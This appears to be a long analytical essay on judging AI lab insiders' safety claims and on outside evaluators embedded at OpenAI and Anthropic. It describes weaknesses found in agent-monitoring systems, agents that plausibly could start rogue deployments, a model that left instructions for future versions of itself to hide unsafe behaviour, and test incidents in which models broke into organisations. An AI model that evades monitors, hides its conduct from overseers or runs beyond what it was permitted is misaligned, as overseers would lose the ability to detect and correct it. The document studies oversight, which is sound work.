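Many people suspect that warnings of doom help to sell AI, because a product that might be powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds powerful enough to do routine office work. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* gives a precedent from 2019, when OpenAI held back its model GPT-2 as too dangerous for general release. The company eventually released it,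 with little effect beyond making people more curious about what OpenAI was building.

Adler takes the opposite view in an essay that the Roots of Progress Institute lists under the title *AI safety warnings are not marketing hype*. Others make the case in more detail. Alexander notes that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that these concerns go back decades, though he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Big Technology argues that warnings that lead politicians to call for hearings and pauses would be "a massive failure" as marketing.

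These replies make it hard to believe that the companies invented the fear to raise their share prices. But a sincere warning can still work as advertising, which is all Serazio's argument requires. The point about history also means that if someone already believed AI could kill everyone before she joined a lab, her saying so afterwards gives the public little evidence of what she learned there.

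The suspicion that warnings about AI are a form of advertising fits executives much better than it fits people who leave and criticise their employer. The claim that OpenAI gave its testers only a week for GPT-4o, for example, makes the company look careless without making the model look impressive.

Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls frontier labs "lousy messengers on AI safety" but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them. Axios observes that a company that warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development sounds as if it is either being hypocritical or using fear as marketing. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* adds that OpenAI has praised democratic control of AI while fighting legislatures that tried to regulate it. That record is a good reason to be sceptical of the labs' advice on regulation,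 but the dangers they warn about could still be real.

*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that arguing about executives' motives cannot establish whether AI is on track to kill everyone. That is right for an argument whose steps are all public, since readers can examine it whoever wrote it, but not for an account of a private event. When a former employee describes what happened in a meeting, her honesty is a large part of the evidence, so her motives matter.

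### Odds that nobody can check

Big Technology calls the risk of extinction from AI "completely unquantifiable" and says that adding a percentage only makes guesswork look mathematical. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that interviewers assume the people building AI know best, and so rarely question where their estimates come from. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* answered only "Wow. Oh my god." when the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the programme that an estimate above 10% was "not unreasonable".

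Waiting will do little to settle whose estimate is right. Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction in the next decade at more than 10%. Suppose his estimate is exactly 10% and a sceptic's is 1%. Hubinger then gives a 90% chance that people will still be here in ten years, and the sceptic gives 99%. If people are still here, a reader who had found the two equally credible should favour the sceptic by only about 52% to 48%. If they are not, nobody will be left to compare the estimates.

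People can test some of the assumptions behind a forecast, such as whether models hide their abilities, before the forecast's outcome is known. Knowing how labs train and test models helps a person judge such assumptions, so an insider's reasons may be well worth reading even when her numerical forecast has little value.

Experts who read the same books and work in the same buildings may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Hubinger's support for Coxon was therefore not independent evidence of the risk.

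### What research on corporate fraud adds

Economists have studied insiders in other industries more systematically. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept only cases against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets and excluded weak ones, such as those dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. For each of the remaining 216 alleged frauds, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first prompted its exposure, and they coded every case twice, a year apart.

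Excluding cases that the company itself revealed, employees revealed 17% of the frauds, more than any other group. Industry regulators and the media revealed 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, only 7%. Dyck and colleagues explain that employees come across this information in their ordinary work, while a regulator has to look for it.

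In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job after they spoke up. Many of those who spoke up said they wouldn't do it again. The paper gives the share of employees who stayed anonymous as 45% in one place and 37% in another. The lower figure fits the rest of its numbers better, since 10 anonymous employees out of 27 leaves 17 named, and 14 of those 17 is 82%.

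Dyck and colleagues also offer some evidence that financial self-interest brought more insiders forward without an obvious surge in bad claims. People who expose fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30% of the money it recovers, and the successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. In healthcare, where such rewards are often available, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. Yet weak lawsuits made up a smaller share of the total there than in other industries.

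These findings apply best to the question of who speaks up. Staff at AI labs also learn things that outsiders can't, and they too risk their careers by revealing them, so silence from those who stay is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Insiders may matter even more for AI, since they brought to light six of the eleven alleged lapses in the labs' own standards. That sample is tiny, but the conclusion is plausible because auditors, analysts and investors search a large listed company's accounts, while an AI lab's safety tests get much less outside attention.

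The study can't show how often insiders are wrong, because the researchers removed weak cases before they began. It also concerns conduct that already broke the law if the allegations were true, whereas much of what worries AI safety staff is legal or hasn't happened yet.

Aviation and nuclear power are closer to AI because the aim there is to prevent accidents. One case in the fraud study involved Northeast Utilities, which ran nuclear plants. An employee there came across misconduct by managers while trying to maintain operational safety standards. In American aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, separately from the regulator that could punish them. NASA cautions that because these reports are voluntary, they can't show how often a problem occurs. Similarly, accounts from former AI staff can reveal a hazard without showing how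 common it is.

### A test for an insider's claim

Six questions are enough to sort most insider claims by reliability. Did the person see what they describe? Is the claim specific enough to be proved wrong? Do documents support it? Has anyone confirmed it independently? What does the person gain or lose by making it? How did the lab respond?

It is best to apply these questions to one claim at a time, since the same person can be an excellent witness on one subject and a poor one on another. Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter is weak on the second question. Griffin points out in *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?* that Sharma wrote of a peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of interconnected crises, which he didn't describe. A reader who took the letter as a report on Anthropic's safety testing would be reading a good deal into it.

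The table applies the questions to two very different claims, one about a testing schedule in 2024 and one about the odds of catastrophe in 2026.

| Question | OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's tests into one week | There is about a 50% chance that AI kills everyone (Irving) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct knowledge | Unclear for the three anonymous sources; yes for the Preparedness team member who also spoke | Long experience of AI research, but nobody can observe the future |
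| Specificity | High: a named model and a length of time | Low: a number with no end date |
| Documents | None published, though work calendars and test logs should exist | None could settle it |
| Independent confirmation | The team member confirmed the main facts; a later report said nine days | Other experts also fear extinction, but may rely on the same arguments |
| Interest | Hard to judge for anonymous sources | Works for a nonprofit research organisation |
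| The lab's answer | Denied cutting corners; admitted the launch was stressful and promised more time | The claim is about AI in general, so no one lab can answer it |

It is reasonable to believe that the GPT-4o tests took about a week, give or take a few days, though whether that was enough time is a separate judgement. The sources for the claim are anonymous, but the team member who confirmed it had no obvious reason to make his own work look hurried.

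Irving's estimate fails most of the questions, though not because he was dishonest. It is good evidence only of what one experienced researcher believes.

If a document or an independent witness confirms an event, it hardly matters whether the insider who reported it was angry or had a book to sell. Motive matters most when there is no other evidence, as with a private conversation between two people. A lab's reply can also be revealing when it avoids the point. For example, if an insider says testers had a week, the lab could dispute that with a dated test log, but replying "We take safety seriously" leaves the claim unanswered.

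## Can outside evaluators replace insider disclosure?

Outside evaluators can check much of what insiders say, but they can't replace insider disclosure. If a former employee claims that testers had only a week to test a model, someone with access to the test logs can confirm or refute the claim without relying on anyone's memory. In 2026, some labs began giving outsiders this kind of access. But the labs choose the evaluators and help decide what the evaluators study, so a problem outside the agreed subject may stay hidden unless an employee mentions it.

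### Organisations that former insiders founded

Beth Barnes, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI, founded METR, which grew out of ARC Evals. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on AGI readiness until 2024, started the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of frontier labs. In May 2026, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, another former OpenAI employee, founded Guidelight AI Standards, which develops safety standards for AI companies. Auditors need standards specific enough to check, and OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk is too vague for that.

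METR has done the most work inside the labs. Its *Featured Research* lists reviews of Anthropic's risk reports going back to October 2025 and a test of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it free access to their models.

For METR's broadest review, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine how AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company. METR was especially concerned about rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the company's efforts to stop them. It expected this to change substantially within months.

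The companies allowed METR to test internal models and read their chains of thought. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's own summary, each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published, but had no editorial control. Google and Meta have produced few insider accounts, so a review like this is one of the few ways the public can learn about their internal agents. METR tentatively plans to repeat the review in late 2026.

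### Why evaluators want to work inside the labs

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model shortly before its release and tested only that version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, as METR had in 2025, that this is too late. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use, and nobody can check that by sending questions to the finished product.

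The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, since a test before release would never have included the research model behind most of it.

OpenAI tried working more closely with outside evaluators that summer. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them and did not let them take their company-issued computers out of the building.

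The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected safeguards already in use, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose what it removed. Some of this secrecy was sensible, because an agent or an attacker might use the full report to learn how to avoid the monitors. But readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed only dangerous details or embarrassing ones as well.

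### The September pledges

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI labs and committed his own company to doing so. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for these assessments. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* describes four areas that outsiders might examine:

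- OpenAI's safety cases, which are its arguments and evidence that a model is safe to train or use
- the most important safeguards, both inside the company and after release
- dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement
- serious incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. Security researchers commonly allow this delay so that they don't reveal a flaw while attackers can still use it. The delay is harder to justify if evaluators find that a company skipped a required review, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

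Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on September 30, 2026. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove a lab's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. It warned that this might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if labs gave the findings little weight in decisions.

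### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

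Anthropic's employees may share other information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that the company encourages this. An evaluator can therefore learn about a problem in conversation without already knowing which document to request.

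Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR may then say publicly whether it thought the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. This is a clear improvement on the summer trial at OpenAI, where readers could not learn that anything had been redacted.

These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over this, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose any limits on their access.

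Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its regulator or remove its examiners, while METR works at Anthropic by agreement with the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier lab. He is reacting to a press announcement but is probably right about the workload, since the three researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face attack had to leave much of their reading to AI models.

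METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the middle tier receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

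The outside check closest to a traditional dangerous-capability evaluation therefore comes with the weakest right to publish. Caution is reasonable because a detailed biological finding could help someone build a weapon, but redactions could address that risk without giving Anthropic a veto over the whole review. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review.

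On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment raised concerns about how close the leading labs are to using AI to build more powerful models autonomously, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Outside evaluators can evidently publish findings that add to pressure to regulate the company that gave them access.

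### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. It called this a first phase, and the agreements differ a good deal:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |
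| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a separate review of monitoring is still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. These claims are specific enough for Apollo to find evidence against them.

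The claim about training has a reported example. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users.

OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code, data and results from reinforcement learning, including the model's rewards and, where available, its reasoning. If a model lied in an exercise and still got a high reward, Apollo should be able to find the exercise and see what the training encouraged. Apollo can also query checkpoints from different stages of training to find out when an unwanted behavior appeared.

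All this applies only to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but promises not to withhold it simply because it looks bad. Apollo can speak only with employees OpenAI has approved, though it may suggest names. If someone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about retaliation therefore has almost no access to Apollo.

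The rule on publishing what employees say is even stricter. thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved engineer says OpenAI switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if the monitoring records showed a gap. Otherwise, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

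This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, and many readers would want an auditor to check a serious allegation before printing it. But an employee's account is most useful when there is no document, which is also when OpenAI's confirmation matters most. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. As at Anthropic, the evaluators may explain how redactions affect their conclusions.

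METR's agreement with OpenAI is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour at a lab that METR proposed in October. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed work is "less expansive". METR will be able to question checkpoints from the chosen run and read that run's records, and should be able to look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It won't learn from this work whether other runs had worse problems.

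Transluce will check the tests themselves, including whether they miss important kinds of behaviour. Transluce and OpenAI plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which OpenAI would explain how test results affect its decisions to release models. That would tell outsiders more about the decisions former employees have complained about.

Goodfire's role is harder to describe as independent oversight. It will use its software to help OpenAI understand and improve its models, which thezvi compares to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

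According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company's protocols require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. The protocols also include a process for resolving disputes. These rules are useful, but a lab that chooses its assessors can still decide not to invite a difficult one back.

### Is this employee-level access?

Ordinary employees don't work under these conditions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. People often discuss a problem on Slack long before anyone puts it in a report. The two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring did so in internal emails, which an assessor reading only test results would not see.

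Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessment teams. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but anyone can compare most of the terms with Altman's promise.

The first phase also concentrates on alignment and safeguards. None of the announced agreements covers OpenAI's tests for biological or cyber capabilities, even though OpenAI listed dangerous capabilities as one of its four areas in September, so they would not resolve Adler's complaint about weak elicitation. METR had also asked to investigate internal incidents, and thezvi notes that none of the agreements is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

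The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October had predicted that the company might retreat from Altman's promise to give outside auditors employee-like access. Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week there, auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary given the promise, and said nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, Tomek Korbak called the promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

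Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but Korbak had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face reviewers and knew what such work requires. His criticism also depends mostly on published terms, so readers don't have to trust him. However, only someone who took part in the negotiations could confirm Balesni's recollection of them.

OpenAI had insisted throughout October that it remained committed to outside assessors. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it also said it agreed with the fired researchers' recommendations. After announcing the terms, it told its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It noted that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors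 were getting "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for important safety claims.

That answer defends the agreements as a beginning, and they are a real improvement on testing a finished model for a few days, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI promised more in September. Anthropic had already shown a month earlier that a lab could offer broader access and still protect its most sensitive secrets. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards wider rights, which suggests it hopes for better terms too.

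Even under Anthropic's arrangement, which keeps architecture off limits, METR might see that a model had become harder to monitor without being told that a design change was the cause.

### What labs could disclose about internal use

Labs could publish some facts about their internal models without any outside evaluator. In April 2026, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues proposed a list of such facts in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. They counted a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work for the lab, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can also use it. A publicly sold model can still do damage if it has access to the company's training systems.

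| Subject | Examples of what a lab would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research and coding; the share of computing power that goes to internally deployed models |
| Use | How long models work without human direction; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | What monitoring is in place; whether anyone has tried to make a model fool it |
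| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company plans to respond to worrying behaviour |

Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure has drawbacks. If a lab revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to automated research, competitors might hurry to do the same. Details of a monitoring system could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade it. The researchers suggest publishing summaries and giving sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders. Labs would report new test scores after every major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

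The proposal would add the most where current rules are vague. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and the European code of practice asks for a description of how a lab uses its models. Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies which details a lab should disclose or make public.

Before the Hugging Face attack, a general statement that OpenAI monitored its internal models would have sounded reassuring, even though the monitoring left out cyber evaluations. A list of what the monitoring did not cover would have revealed that gap.

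In September, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank, made the related complaint that labs often run their most powerful models internally with important safeguards off (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan said these models may not have gone through much safety testing, and that published evaluations might not reflect how the labs had used them. He thought missing safeguards were "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but didn't name a specific one.

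There is good evidence that labs have run tests without some safeguards. OpenAI has acknowledged this for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions when they broke into three organisations during a test. But labs have a legitimate reason to remove some safeguards for tests. These incidents don't show how often safeguards are missing from ordinary internal work, and Chan and Manning, who are outside researchers, gave no count.

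### Audits in law and the White House accord

Almost all the access described so far is voluntary. Illinois will change this for some developers by requiring annual audits from 2028, and California has a registry for AI auditors. A lab can't cancel a legally required audit because it disliked the last one. But the requirement doesn't guarantee a useful audit, because auditors can only check a lab against the rules that exist, and a registry alone doesn't give them access to internal messages.

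On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it.

OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That may well be true, since the accord commits OpenAI to independent assessments only in general terms, but meeting that commitment would not fulfil Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access.

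Prosecutors and regulators can sometimes compel a lab to provide information that an invited evaluator can only request. California sued OpenAI the week of its November announcement. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI will have a chance to contest these allegations. If the case proceeds, the state can seek internal documents and question employees under oath, including those OpenAI would not have chosen for an outside assessor to interview.

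### What only an employee is likely to know

Evaluators are often better than employees at establishing what a model did. No employee could have counted the messages between about 1,200 agents from memory, but METR and Redwood could search the records. An outsider may also attack a monitor in a way its builders would not think of. Employees usually know more than evaluators about what people did.

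| Question | Evaluator with good access | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| What did a model do during a run? | Can search the records, if the lab hands them over | May know only part of it |
| Can a model fool the monitors? | Can test this directly | Can test it, but may share the designers' assumptions |
| How long did testing take? | Can check the logs | Testers usually know |
| Did executives reject a warning? | Needs internal messages or private interviews | The people who gave the warning know |
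| What did an executive say in a private meeting? | Can rarely establish it | People in the room know |
| What did the lab keep from the evaluator? | May notice a gap, but not what is missing | Staff who handled the request may know |

With access to the right records, an outside evaluator could have checked three of the six alleged lapses that insiders revealed by establishing how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o and its 2025 models, and how much computing power the superalignment team received. Two others concern what Altman allegedly told colleagues about safety approvals. Records could show whether an approval existed, but an evaluator would first have to learn from someone present what he had said. The sixth, Microsoft's test in India, took place at a partner company, where an evaluator stationed at OpenAI might never have looked.

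Assessors working under OpenAI's November agreements would probably have uncovered none of the six, because the agreements don't cover past testing schedules, the use of computing power or safety approvals. This is mainly a problem of scope, and OpenAI could fix much of it by letting assessors check whether the company follows its own framework.

Evaluators and employees are most effective together. An employee can tell an evaluator which run to examine, and the evaluator can then confirm the problem from the records without naming the source. This works only if the employee can speak without the company knowing. METR's proposal for private interviews would allow that, but OpenAI's rule on unapproved contacts does not. An employee who ignored that rule might also have no protection under SB 53.
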